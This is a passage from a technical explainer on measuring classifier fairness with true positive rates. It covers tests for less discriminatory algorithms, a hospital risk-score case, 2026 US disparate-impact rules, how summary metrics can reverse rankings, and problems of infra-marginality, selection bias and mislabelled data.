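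1. Choose the measures of accuracy and fairness, the algorithms to allow (for example, only those that ignore race) and the size of improvement to test for.
2. Split the data randomly into two parts.
3. Use the first part to find a promising candidate by any method.
4. On the second part, test whether the candidate is more accurate for the first group, more accurate for the second and has a smaller gap. Calculate a p-value for each claim with the bootstrap and keep the largest of the three.
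5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random splits and take the median of the resulting p-values. At the 5% significance level, conclude that a better algorithm exists if the median is below 0.025.

Step 4 uses the largest p-value because all three claims have to be true. An analyst could extend the test to the nine claims in the three-profession example, or to the 84 claims for the 28 occupations in Bias in Bios. The test needs no Bonferroni correction, because the conclusion can be wrong only if a false claim passes its own test. But a single small, noisy cell could prevent the analyst from confirming a real improvement.

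Repeating the split protects against manipulation. With one split, someone who wanted to prove discrimination could quietly keep splitting the data until they got a low p-value. The median p-value across many splits is much harder to influence. The threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.025 because the splits reuse the same people and aren't independent. If each split gives a false alarm at most 2.5% of the time, then on average at most 2.5% of the splits give one, so the probability that half or more of them do can't exceed 5%.

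Auerbach and colleagues require a strict improvement for both groups. For surgeons, B finds the same share of men as A, so it wouldn't count as an improvement. The analyst could avoid this by deciding in advance to accept a small loss, such as by requiring a TPR for men above 95% of A's, which would lower the threshold from 0.80 to 0.76.

If the test finds an improvement, it doesn't matter how crude the search was. If it finds none, the reason may be that no better algorithm exists, that there is too little data, or that the search was poor. Liu and Molinari avoid the search by estimating the whole frontier and testing whether the current algorithm is on it, but their method, unlike the search-based test, can't handle restrictions such as a cap on the number of people selected.

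### The hospital algorithm

Auerbach and colleagues applied their test to a commercial algorithm that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had studied in 2019. A large academic hospital used the algorithm to choose patients for a programme of intensive care management, and automatically enrolled those with the top 3% of risk scores. The algorithm predicted patients' healthcare costs, which are a poor measure of illness if some people have less access to care.

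The data covered 43,202 White and 5,582 Black patients. Auerbach and colleagues trained new models to predict each patient's number of active chronic illnesses in the following year, without using race, and kept the 3% limit. They measured accuracy by the average number of illnesses among the patients enrolled, on the reasoning that the programme should go to the sickest people. These are the averages over seven random splits, with a random forest as the new model:

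| | Hospital's algorithm | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses per Black patient enrolled | 6.54 | 7.60 |
| Illnesses per White patient enrolled | 5.13 | 7.35 |
| Gap | 1.41 | 0.25 |

The Black patients enrolled by the hospital's algorithm were sicker on average than the White patients, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get in. The new model selected sicker patients from both groups and nearly closed the gap. The median p-value was 0.0001, far below 0.025. Further tests supported a reduction in the gap of up to 64% with no loss of accuracy for either group. Linear regression gave nearly identical results, so the improvement didn't depend on a sophisticated model.

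The result depends on the hospital's purpose. When Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by the healthcare costs of enrolled patients and kept the same measure of fairness, they could no longer show that a better algorithm existed. A hospital that could legitimately aim to enrol its most expensive patients would therefore have a stronger defence.

None of these figures is a TPR, because they describe only the patients who got a place. To compare TPRs, an analyst would have to define who needed the programme, perhaps everyone with at least five chronic illnesses, and calculate what share of those patients in each group was enrolled. The same test would then work, and the 3% limit would prevent a candidate classifier from winning by enrolling everyone.

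### Less discriminatory alternatives in US law

The test matters legally because of the disparate impact doctrine, which covers practices that harm one protected group more than another, even unintentionally. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes the three steps that courts generally follow in employment cases. First, the person suing shows that a practice led to systematically different outcomes for a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the person suing can still win by proving that the employer could have used a less discriminatory alternative, which serves the same goal with less disparity and without undue hardship.

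*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines such an alternative as an algorithm with fairness-accuracy dominance over the current one. This definition is demanding. An alternative that found ten more female surgeons and two fewer male surgeons wouldn't qualify because men would do worse, even though it might suit an employer at least as well and reduce the disparity.

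Courts and regulators also tend to measure disparity differently, often by comparing selection rates (the share of each group that gets the favourable outcome) without separating people who truly belong to the class from those who don't. Longstanding Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact.

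In the three-profession example, 100 of the 750 women and 400 of the 750 men are surgeons. Even a perfect classifier would select 13% of the women and 53% of the men, a ratio of 0.25, so it would look discriminatory. If the comparison covers only true surgeons, though, the selection rate is the TPR. A's ratio is then 0.60/0.80, or 0.75, which would fail the four-fifths test, and B's is 0.70/0.80, or about 0.88, which would pass.

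Some legal scholars argue that companies have a duty to look for less discriminatory algorithms, which raises the question of when they can stop looking. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes an answer for developers who retrain a model with different random seeds, which often produces models with similar accuracy but different disparate impact. Its method estimates an upper limit on how much the disparity could fall with more retraining, and a developer could show that estimate to a court. The limit applies only to retraining the same kind of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its example, recommends searching across different types of model too.

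### Federal and state rules in late 2026

US federal agencies largely abandoned disparate impact during 2026. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional, as Knappenberger (2026) reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The office believes disparate-impact claims should succeed only against practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It would also let employers justify a practice by showing only that it is rational or helpful, and would require any alternative to be equally effective. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

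For the hospital case, Auerbach and colleagues had suggested that the Department of Health and Human Services could use their test to enforce Title VI, the civil rights law for organisations that receive federal funding. The department has since issued a final rule, summarised in KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), that eliminates disparate impact as a basis for finding discrimination under Title VI. Only the funding agencies can enforce Title VI against unintentional discrimination, so patients can't bring these claims themselves.

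Other departments made similar changes. The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations (Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026)), and the Education Department followed in July (ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026)). In August the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and other agencies had already done (Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026)). The commission argued that such cases exceed its authority and effectively make companies consider race (Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

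Employers can still face disparate-impact claims because Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, and private individuals can sue under it. The Justice Department's opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts. Using B for women and A for men also remains risky, since the agencies object to decisions based on race or sex.

States have their own laws, which don't depend on the federal agencies' rules. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups. Under California regulations that took effect in October 2025, whether an employer tested its software for bias can be evidence for or against the employer in a discrimination case.

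## What single-number summaries hide, and how the choice of summary picks the winner

When neither classifier dominates the other, analysts often combine all the cells into a single score and pick the classifier that scores better. A single score makes it practical to choose among 20 models with 56 cells each. But there are many ways to combine the cells, and in the three-profession example some give A the better score and others give B the better score.

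### Combining the cells in two steps

Han and colleagues break most aggregate scores into two steps. The analyst first combines the subgroups within each profession into one number, then combines those numbers across professions. For example, the analyst might take the size of the gap in each profession and then average the sizes.

The first step can use any of three quantities. One is the TPR itself, which Han and colleagues call the score. Another is the gap, which they define as the distance between a subgroup's TPR and the average for the profession. With only women and men, the two distances add up to the difference between their TPRs, so averaging the distances ranks classifiers in the same order as the size of that difference. The third is the ratio, a subgroup's TPR divided by the average, though some versions divide the lowest TPR by the highest.

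The gap between two groups' true positive rates and the ratio of those rates can rank classifiers differently. Suppose one classifier finds 5% of female rappers and 10% of male rappers, and another finds 80% and 90%. The first has the smaller gap, 5 points against 10. But its ratio is 0.50, against 0.89 for the second, so by that measure it is much less fair. If we divide the miss rates instead, the ratio is 90/95, or 0.95, for the first classifier and 10/20, or 0.50, for the second, so the first looks fairer again.

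Other scores count how often a gap stays within a tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, A passes in two of the three professions and B in none. With a tolerance of 15 points, A still passes in two and B passes in all three.

The order of the calculation also affects which classifier looks fairer. If the analyst averages over professions first, A's TPR is 76.7% for women and 83.3% for men, and B's is 80.7% for women and 76.7% for men. The difference is 6.7 points for A and 4 points for B, so B looks fairer. If the analyst takes the size of each profession's gap first and then averages, the result is still 6.7 points for A but 10.7 for B, so A looks fairer. B's result changes because its gaps of −10, +12 and +10 points partly cancel in the first calculation, whereas A has a gap in only one profession.

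Similar cancelling can happen inside a model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favours a group because of one feature and penalises it because of another. The group's overall results can look fair even though the model applies different standards to its members.

### The generalized mean

Most rules for combining the values are versions of the generalized mean, a family of averages with an exponent p that sets how much the highest or lowest values count:

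Mₚ(v₁, …, vₙ) = ((v₁ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. Raising p gives more influence to the highest values and lowering it gives more to the lowest. At the extremes, the formula returns the highest or lowest value alone. The table applies it to the six TPRs of each classifier and to the sizes of their three gaps. (Negative exponents don't work for gaps because a gap can be zero.)

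| Exponent p | Usual name | A's rates | B's rates | A's gaps | B's gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Lowest value | 0.60 | 0.70 | – | – |
| −5 | None | 0.749 | 0.771 | – | – |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.785 | 0.781 | – | – |
| 1 | Average | 0.800 | 0.787 | 0.067 | 0.107 |
| 2 | Root mean square | 0.806 | 0.789 | 0.115 | 0.107 |
| +∞ | Highest value | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

A has the higher average rate and the smaller average gap. But B's lowest rate is higher (0.70 against 0.60), and its largest gap is smaller (0.12 against 0.20). B scores better on rates when the exponent is below about −1.8, and on gaps when the exponent is above about 1.8.

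This is because A has one serious weakness, female surgeons, while B's weaknesses are milder but more widespread. An average counts one 20-point gap the same as two 10-point gaps. The root mean square squares the gaps first, so the 20-point gap counts twice as much as the two smaller ones together.

All these exponents have legitimate uses. Han and colleagues cite a public competition in toxic comment detection that combined the groups' results with p = −5, to give the most weight to the groups each model served worst. The root mean square is common in work on Bias in Bios. Proskurina and colleagues average the squared gaps without taking the root, which ranks classifiers in the same order but gives much smaller numbers (0.013 for A and 0.011 for B). According to Lum and colleagues, software toolkits differ too. Microsoft's Fairlearn uses the highest and lowest group results, while LinkedIn's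 LiFT uses an inequality index from economics.

B has the smaller root-mean-square gap, but A would have the smaller one if B had found 67 of the 100 female surgeons instead of 70. Summaries that emphasise extremes often depend on the results for a few people in this way, and noise tends to inflate their values.

### Scores that depend on one cell

Toolkits often return only the most extreme difference. Fairlearn's guide *Common fairness metrics* describes a function for equalized odds that returns the largest difference between groups in either TPR or false positive rate, whichever is bigger. In the guide's example, with 18 people in three groups, the function returns 1.0, the worst possible value, even though the TPRs differ by only 0.2. The 1.0 comes from the false positive rates, where one group's rate is based on two people and another's on one. Someone who saw only the 1.0 might try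 to fix the wrong problem, or one that doesn't exist.

Small cells can also ruin a generalized mean with a negative exponent. If a classifier misses the only rapper in a cell, its TPR there is zero, and so is its overall score, however well it does for everyone else.

### How large professions swamp small ones

Analysts can also give the cells different weights:

(w₁v₁ᵖ + … + wₙvₙᵖ)^(1/p), where the weights add up to 1

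Accuracy is one example. When each person gets exactly one label, accuracy is the average (p = 1) of the TPRs, weighted by each cell's share of the people tested. A correctly labels 1,230 of the 1,500 people (82.0%), and B correctly labels 1,213 (80.9%). B's 10-point improvement for female surgeons adds only 0.7 points to its accuracy because they make up one-fifteenth of the people tested.

The imbalance is much greater in real data. In the labelled training data that Han and colleagues describe, there are 98 professors for every rapper. If the test data has the same mix, raising the TPR for professors by one percentage point adds as much to accuracy as raising the TPR for rappers from 0% to 98%. A developer who chooses models by accuracy therefore gives almost no weight to the TPR for rappers.

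Giving every profession the same weight solves this but makes the summary noisier, because the rate estimated from a few dozen rappers then counts as much as the rate estimated from thousands of professors. Equal weights are not neutral, and neither is any other set of weights.

### When pooling reverses a pattern

Pooling the professions into one rate for women and one for men can produce a pattern that no profession shows. A correctly labels 620 of the 750 women and 610 of the 750 men, which puts women 1.3 points ahead. Yet women are 20 points behind among surgeons and level with men among nurses and teachers. They come out ahead overall because more than half of the women are nurses, whom A labels correctly most often, while more than half of the men are surgeons.

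This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern disappears or reverses when groups are combined. A famous case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) gives the overall admission rates as 44% for men and 35% for women, which suggests discrimination against women. But according to Fairlearn, when researchers examined the 85 departments separately, they found bias against women in four and against men in six. Women tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into.

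Pooling can also hide a real problem. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) studied whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The pooled results showed no such effect, but separating them by context showed significantly worse results in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

Pooling changes which of classifiers A and B looks fairer. With the three professions pooled, B correctly labels 84.7% of women and 77.1% of men, a gap of 7.6 points, which is much larger than A's. B had the smaller gap when the analyst averaged each gender's rates over the three professions. Both calculations compare "women's TPR" with "men's TPR", so readers of a paper that uses only those terms can't tell which calculation it means.

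### Conflicting summaries of the same language models

Published results on Bias in Bios show the same kind of conflict. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* compares several ways of reducing bias in language models, and reports both an overall TPR gap between women and men and the root-mean-square gap across occupations. One of the methods, DDP, changes the prompt. Another, BBA, identifies artificial neurons that contribute to bias and fixes their values. These are some of the results, with the difference in accuracy worked out from the published figures:

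| Model and method | Accuracy (%) | Women's accuracy minus men's (points) | Overall TPR gap (points) | Root-mean-square gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, unchanged | 72.44 | 7.23 | 6.05 | 28.50 |
| Llama-3.1 with DDP | 77.11 | 6.17 | 5.72 | 30.41 |
| Llama-3.2, unchanged | 71.47 | 6.16 | 4.50 | 25.61 |
| Llama-3.2 with DDP | 54.92 | 2.22 | 1.20 | 29.08 |
| Llama-3.2 with BBA | 75.00 | 9.40 | 1.02 | 10.48 |

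DDP slightly shrinks Llama-3.1's overall gap but increases its root-mean-square gap. The conflict is greater for Llama-3.2, where DDP removes nearly three-quarters of the overall gap but increases the typical gap within an occupation and lowers accuracy by more than 16 points. The overall gap could shrink while the gaps within occupations grow if those gaps run in opposite directions and cancel out.

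BBA does well on both measures of TPR, yet women's lead in accuracy grows from 6 points to 9. Both can be true because a gender's accuracy depends heavily on the occupations most common among its members, while the two TPR measures evidently weight occupations differently.

The overall gap and the root-mean-square gap moved in opposite directions in four of the 14 comparisons between an unchanged Llama model and a debiased one. Two of the four used the Auto-Debias method, and in one of those two, both changes were less than 0.1 points and could easily be noise.

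### Distance to the optimum

Developers usually want accuracy as well as fairness, so they often combine the two. Han and colleagues use the distance to the optimum, which treats accuracy and a fairness score as coordinates on a chart and measures how far a model is from the perfect corner:

distance = √((1 − accuracy)² + (1 − fairness)²)

One study compared four methods of reducing bias on Bias in Bios. INLP repeatedly removes information about a person's group from the numbers that represent the text. ADV, DADV and A-ADV use adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict the person's group from the classifier's internal representation and the classifier is trained to make this difficult. Each method has a setting for how strongly it acts, so it produces a range of models that trade accuracy for fairness to different degrees.

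To compare the methods, a researcher first has to pick one model from each range. Han and colleagues tried seven rules for picking it, using separate development data, and then measured the distance on the test data. Shorter distances, shown here multiplied by 100, are better:

| Rule for picking the model | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest distance | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.9 |
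| Highest accuracy | 41.9 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest accuracy if fairness rises at least 5 points | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | 39.5 |
| Highest accuracy if fairness rises at least 10 points | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 39.0 |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | 39.9 | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness if accuracy falls at most 5 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | 40.4 | 43.8 |
| Highest fairness if accuracy falls at most 10 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 |

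Each of the four methods wins under at least one rule, so a researcher who had invented any of them could find a reasonable-sounding rule that put it first. But some of the differences are small, and results varied between runs. Under the first rule, for example, the standard deviation of A-ADV's fairness score was 7.7 points.

The "highest fairness" rule picks an INLP model with a perfect fairness score and an accuracy of 29.8%. A program that labels everyone a professor would have about the same accuracy and also no gaps between subgroups.

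### The weights inside the distance

The distance formula has no visible weights, but it still implies a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and that trade-off changes from model to model. A one-point gain always shortens the distance more when it is in whichever measure is further from perfect. The INLP model picked by the first rule has an accuracy of 81.4% and a fairness score of 62.4%, so one more point of fairness shortens its distance as much as two more points of accuracy. The A-ADV model has an accuracy of 69.7% and a fairness score of 78.8%, so one more point of accuracy shortens its distance as much as about 1.4 more points of fairness.

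The result also depends on where the perfect corner is. Nobody expects 100% accuracy on this task, and Han and colleagues suggest the untreated model's 82% accuracy as a sensible alternative. With that target, the distances for the models in the first row become 23.8 for ADV, 24.5 for A-ADV, 24.8 for DADV and 37.6 for INLP, which moves ADV from third to first.

A model that beats another on both accuracy and fairness always has the shorter distance to the ideal point, but its TPR may still be lower for some groups. A model can even have the shorter distance when its TPR is lower for every group. Suppose a classifier finds 75% of women and 95% of men in a profession with equal numbers of each. Its overall TPR is 85% and its gap is 20 points. If fairness is 100 minus the gap, its distance from 100% TPR and 100 fairness is 25. A second classifier finds 74% of women and 80% of men, so its overall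 TPR is 77%, its gap is 6 points and its distance is 23.8. The second classifier wins by levelling down, since it has a smaller gap but finds fewer women and fewer men.

Han and colleagues avoid picking one model from each method by measuring the area under the trade-off curve. They plot the accuracy and fairness of all the models a method can produce, keep those that no other model beats on both, and calculate the area under the resulting curve. DADV has the largest area (44.5), followed by A-ADV (44.0), ADV (43.6) and INLP (39.8).

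The area under the full curve suits researchers comparing methods, but an employer will use only one model. It also includes parts of the curve where accuracy is far too low for practical use. Han and colleagues therefore propose a partial area that counts only acceptable models, such as those with an accuracy above 49%. The curves of DADV and A-ADV cross, so the choice of cutoff could change which one wins.

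### Making the weight visible

Kher and colleagues put the weight in the formula, where readers can see it and argue about it. They score each model as

accuracy − λ × gap

and describe λ (lambda) as a statement of how much accuracy someone is willing to give up for fairness. In their test of 16 language models on Bias in Bios, where the gap measures differences in predicted occupations, Gemma2-9B has the best score until λ reaches about 2.8. Qwen3-8B is then best until about 5.1, and above that the winner is SmolLM2-1.7B, which is right only 28.7% of the time. Anyone who chose SmolLM2-1.7B on this basis would have to defend giving up more than five points of accuracy to reduce the gap by one.

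Making λ visible doesn't remove the earlier choices, though. Two people could agree on how much fairness matters and still choose different classifiers because they measured the gap differently. With the root-mean-square gap, B wins once λ exceeds about 1.4. With the largest gap, B wins once λ exceeds 0.14. With the average gap, A wins whatever λ is, because it has both the higher accuracy and the smaller gap.

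### How often fairness metrics disagree

Changing the test data can affect some metrics more than others. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, trained one occupation classifier on Bias in Bios and tested it on three datasets: the original test set, a version with examples removed so that every profession had equal numbers of women and men, and a version balanced by repeating examples. The sum of the TPR gaps across professions stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. Each TPR is calculated within one gender and one profession, so changing the number of people in that group shouldn't change it much.

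Precision behaved very differently from the TPR. On the original data, the precision gap between women and men tended to favour women in the professions where they were most common, with a correlation of 0.71. On the balanced versions, the same classifier showed the opposite pattern, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.89. Precision, unlike the TPR, falls when few of the people tested truly belong to the class, as with male nurses in the original data.

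Orgad and Belinkov also reviewed 36 papers on reducing gender bias. Many didn't measure how bias affected performance on a practical task, and those that did usually reported three metrics or fewer, typically without explaining the choice. Orgad and Belinkov recommend that researchers justify the metric they use or report many.

*One Model Many Scores* (2023) examined models that predict public health insurance coverage and found that evaluation decisions alone could give the same model very different fairness scores. Someone could therefore deliberately make a discriminating model look fair by changing only how they evaluate it, which the paper calls fairness hacking. It recommends calculating the results under every reasonable combination of decisions and showing them all. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) compared many debiasing methods and found that their rankings also changed from one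 dataset to another, and that none consistently did best.

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) reports disagreement between metrics, but its results can't show how metrics behave for real demographic groups because it grouped people by the first letter of their names. It proposes an index in which zero means that the metrics agree perfectly and values above 1 indicate substantial disagreement. The index was between 1.10 and 1.14 for one face recognition model and between 0.99 and 1.05 for another.

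The index is also flawed because its published formula treats high accuracy and low error as opposites. In the paper's example, accuracy falls steadily from group A to group D while both error rates rise, so A is served best and D worst on all three measures. The formula still gives an index of about 0.91 for these four groups. Replacing accuracy with the share of wrong answers reduces the index to 0.02. Much of the reported disagreement may therefore come from the formula.

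### What to print beside a summary

A summary is useful for narrowing down a long list, such as finding the five most promising of 50 checkpoints before reading their subgroup TPRs. It can also reveal a problem, such as a drop in the lowest TPR after an update. In both cases developers use the summary to decide what to examine more closely, so a poor choice of exponent does limited harm.

When a summary determines which classifier people will use, the analyst should choose the formula before seeing the results and explain the choice. Han and colleagues recommend using the lowest true positive rate if the main concern is how well the worst-served group does. If the concern is inequality between groups, they recommend gaps, or ratios when relative differences matter more. Their reporting checklist includes the unit and the rule for each of the two steps, along with the reasons.

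The table of rates, or the confusion matrices behind it, should accompany any summary so that readers can apply a different formula. Since many won't, the text should also name the cell with the lowest rate, say which subgroup the largest gap favours, and mention any reasonable summary that reverses the result. For A and B that takes only a few sentences:

A labels 1,230 of the 1,500 people correctly, and B labels 1,213 correctly. A's largest gap between women and men is 20 points, among surgeons, where it finds 60 of the 100 women and 320 of the 400 men. B's largest gap is 12 points, among nurses, where it finds 360 of the 400 women and 78 of the 100 men. A has the smaller average gap, but B has the smaller root-mean-square gap. B's advantage depends on its higher true positive rate for female surgeons, and that difference from A could be due to chance.

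## When a difference in true positive rates is evidence of unfairness

Analysts often treat a gap in true positive rates as a sign of bias. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity*, a test of programs that grade lung disease in COVID-19 patients, counted any gap of more than 10 percentage points between groups as evidence of bias. By that rule, classifier A is biased against female surgeons, since it finds 60% of them and 80% of male surgeons.

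A gap can also have other causes. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that even the best possible predictor usually has unequal TPRs when the groups' data differ. Such a predictor gives each person the exact probability of belonging to the class, based on all the available information, so collecting more biographies of the same kind wouldn't close its gap.

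### An accurate score with a 27-point gap

Suppose a program estimates the probability that each biography belongs to a surgeon and labels everyone above 50% a surgeon. Its scores are well calibrated for both groups, which means that among people with a score of 90%, for example, 90% really are surgeons. These invented figures cover 200 women and 200 men, half of them surgeons in each group:

| Score | Women | Surgeons among them | Men | Surgeons among them |
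|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70 | 63 | 100 | 90 |
| 40% | 80 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 100 | 10 |

The program finds 63 of the 100 female surgeons and 90 of the 100 male surgeons. Yet it uses one threshold for everyone, a given score means the same for women and men, and precision is 90% for both. The gap arises because the men's biographies are fairly clear about whether the person is a surgeon, while 80 of the women's are ambiguous.

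*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality. The people at the margin, just above or below the threshold, reveal whether both groups face the same standard. A TPR also counts people far from the threshold, so it depends heavily on how each group's probabilities are spread out.

To equalise the rates by finding 90 of the female surgeons, the program would have to label about 68 of the 80 women with a score of 40% as surgeons, and about 40 of those labels would be wrong.

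The groups in this example contain the same share of surgeons. When the shares differ, a further conflict appears, which *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) proved for tools that predict reoffending. If π is the share of a group that belongs to the class, then

false positive rate = TPR × π/(1 − π) × (1 − precision)/precision

Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 70% and a precision of 80% in each of two groups. If half of the first group belongs to the class, the false positive rate in that group is 17.5%. If a fifth of the second group belongs to the class, the false positive rate there is 4.4%. An imperfect classifier therefore can't equalise TPR, precision and false positive rate when the class is more common in one group than in the other. COMPAS had roughly equal precision for Black and White defendants at cutoffs of 4 and above, but its error rates were unequal across the whole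 range of cutoffs.

### Which differences leave the rates comparable

Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to describe six ways in which groups' data can differ. Two of them show why the cause of a difference in true positive rates matters.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs differs between groups, but the same input gives the same probability of each label in every group. For example, women's biographies might be vaguer on average, but a vague biography is equally likely to be a surgeon's whether it describes a woman or a man. Even the ideal model will then usually have unequal TPRs, as in the example above.

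Under label shift, the groups differ in the proportion of people who belong to the class, but members of the class look alike in both groups. For example, there may be fewer female surgeons, but their biographies read just like those of male surgeons. Any classifier that ignores gender, however accurate, then has the same TPR for both. Label shift is the only one of the six patterns that guarantees comparable TPRs. So a real gap from a classifier that ignores gender rules out label shift and shows that female and male surgeons' biographies differ in some way that affects the classifier. The gap doesn't show whether a better classifier could have handled the difference.

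The guarantee no longer holds if the classifier uses gender. In the three-profession example, the women include 100 surgeons and 400 nurses, and the men include 400 surgeons and 100 nurses. If a certain wording is three times as common among surgeons as among nurses, then, leaving teachers aside, the odds that a man whose biography has this wording is a surgeon are 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. For a woman, the odds are 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. The most accurate predictor would label him a surgeon and her a nurse, even if their biographies differed only in a pronoun.

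Most people would object to that, and here the gap in TPRs would be good evidence for their complaint. Hardt and colleagues designed equalized odds partly to prohibit classifiers from using group membership as a stand-in for the outcome.

### Weighting people to make the groups comparable

Pfohl and colleagues recommend running a weighted evaluation alongside the ordinary one to find out whether a difference in the data explains a gap. The analyst chooses something to hold constant, such as the inputs or the model's score. To hold the inputs constant for women, the analyst estimates from each biography the probability that its subject is a woman, then weights everyone in the test set, including men, by that probability. The weighted test set then has the same mix of biographies as the women. If its TPR matches the women's actual TPR, the mix of biographies explains why the women's rate differs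 from the overall rate.

The researchers tested this on simulated data, with 50,000 cases for training and 20,000 for testing in each setting. For models without access to group membership, holding the inputs constant removed the differences only under covariate shift, or when the groups' inputs barely overlapped. This held for TPRs and several other measures. Giving the models group membership generally improved their predictions in the settings without covariate shift, but didn't reliably raise TPRs. Often the TPR improved while the false positive rate got worse, or the reverse.

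They then used California census data from 2013 to 2018, divided into six racial and ethnic groups. One task was to predict who earned over $50,000. The share who did ranged from 20% of Hispanic people to 50% of White people. Differences in the inputs explained much of the variation in performance across groups on this task, but less on the second task, which was to predict who had public health insurance. On that second task, knowing a person's group improved predictions for nearly every group. Nobody knows the true causal structure behind census data, so we can't tell from these results how much of the remaining variation is unfair.

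Weighting can also make a bad model look fair. Suppose a classifier's training data includes very few biographies of the kind women tend to have, and it classifies them poorly. It will do just as poorly on the few men with similar biographies. When the analyst uses weighting to hold the inputs constant, the difference in true positive rates disappears, although a better-trained classifier might have found many more of the women.

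### The adjusted true positive rate

*Assessing Algorithm Fairness Requires Adjustment for Risk Distribution Differences* proposes a more specific remedy, the adjusted TPR. It estimates what a group's TPR would be if its members' probabilities were spread out like those of a reference group. In symbols,

adjusted TPR = (sum of w × r for people above the threshold) / (sum of w × r for everyone in the group)

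Here r is the real probability that someone with a given score belongs to the class, estimated separately for each group. The weight w is the share of the reference group with that value of r, divided by the share of the person's own group with the same value.

If men are the reference group in the example with 200 women and 200 men, each woman who scores 90% gets a weight of 50/35, or 1.43, because 50% of the men and 35% of the women have that score. Women who score 40% get a weight of zero because no men do, and women who score 10% get 50/25, or 2. The women's adjusted TPR is then 90 / (90 + 10), or 90%, the same as the men's, so the whole 27-point gap came from the difference in how the two groups' scores are spread.

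If the program had instead scored women at 45% when their real probability was 90%, they would have fallen below the threshold and a gap would have remained after the adjustment. The paper reports tests of the method on simulations with various errors of this kind and on hospital data, where a model predicts which patients will die within six months so that doctors can refer them for palliative care.

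The method requires enough people to estimate the real probabilities in each group, and the groups' scores have to overlap. If women were the reference group in the example, the calculation would fail because no man scores 40%, so there would be no men to weight at that score. The analyst must therefore justify the choice of reference group.

The adjustment also relies on the model's own scores to measure how hard each person was to classify. A program that ignored half of what women wrote could still be well calibrated while giving many women a probability of 40%, and anyone using the adjusted TPR would attribute the gap to the women's lower probabilities. The adjusted TPR can show that a classifier treats people with equal estimated probabilities differently, but not that it should have estimated those probabilities better.

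### When the data leaves people out

All of this assumes that the test data represents the people the classifier will be used on. Selection bias occurs when some people are more likely than others to end up in the data.

The effect of selection into the dataset depends on what determines who is included. If only half as many female surgeons as male surgeons have online biographies, and which women have them is random, the measured TPR for female surgeons is noisier but still right on average. If the women who have online biographies mostly have long, detailed ones, the measured TPR will probably be too high for female surgeons in general.

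Training on such data can cause problems even when the selection is random within each cell. In one simulation, Pfohl and colleagues kept 80% of the negatives in both groups, but 50% of the positives in one group and 25% in the other. By Bayes' theorem, if a model fits the remaining data perfectly and knows each person's group, it will score someone whose true probability is 50% at 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. A calibration check on data collected in the same way would not reveal this error. The analyst needs outside knowledge of how people got into the data, and weighting by the inputs or the score can't replace that knowledge.

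### When the labels are wrong

Errors in the labels are a more basic problem, because they change who counts as a true positive. *Easy ensemble classifier-group and intersectional fairness and threshold (EEC-GIFT)*, a study of lung cancer screening, had to assume that its data on Black and White participants was representative and free of bias. According to the paper, if that assumption were false, a fully accurate classifier that satisfied equal opportunity might still be unfair.

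Suppose 100 Black and 100 White patients have lung cancer, and doctors have diagnosed 60 of the Black patients and 90 of the White patients. A model trained on the records flags 80% of the diagnosed patients and 20% of the undiagnosed ones in each group:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed, and flagged by the model | 48 of 60 | 72 of 90 |
| Undiagnosed, and flagged by the model | 8 of 40 | 2 of 10 |
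| TPR according to the records | 80% | 80% |
| TPR among everyone with cancer | 56% | 74% |

The records show no gap because the undiagnosed patients count as negatives. The model has reproduced the doctors' failure, and equal TPRs hide it.

The labels in Bias in Bios can be wrong too. For example, a practising surgeon whose biography opens by calling her a professor is labelled a professor. A classifier that predicts surgeon for her has a lower TPR for professors as a result, and its TPR for surgeons doesn't rise. If these labelling errors are more common for one gender, they will distort the TPR gap between genders.

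### Swapping the gender words

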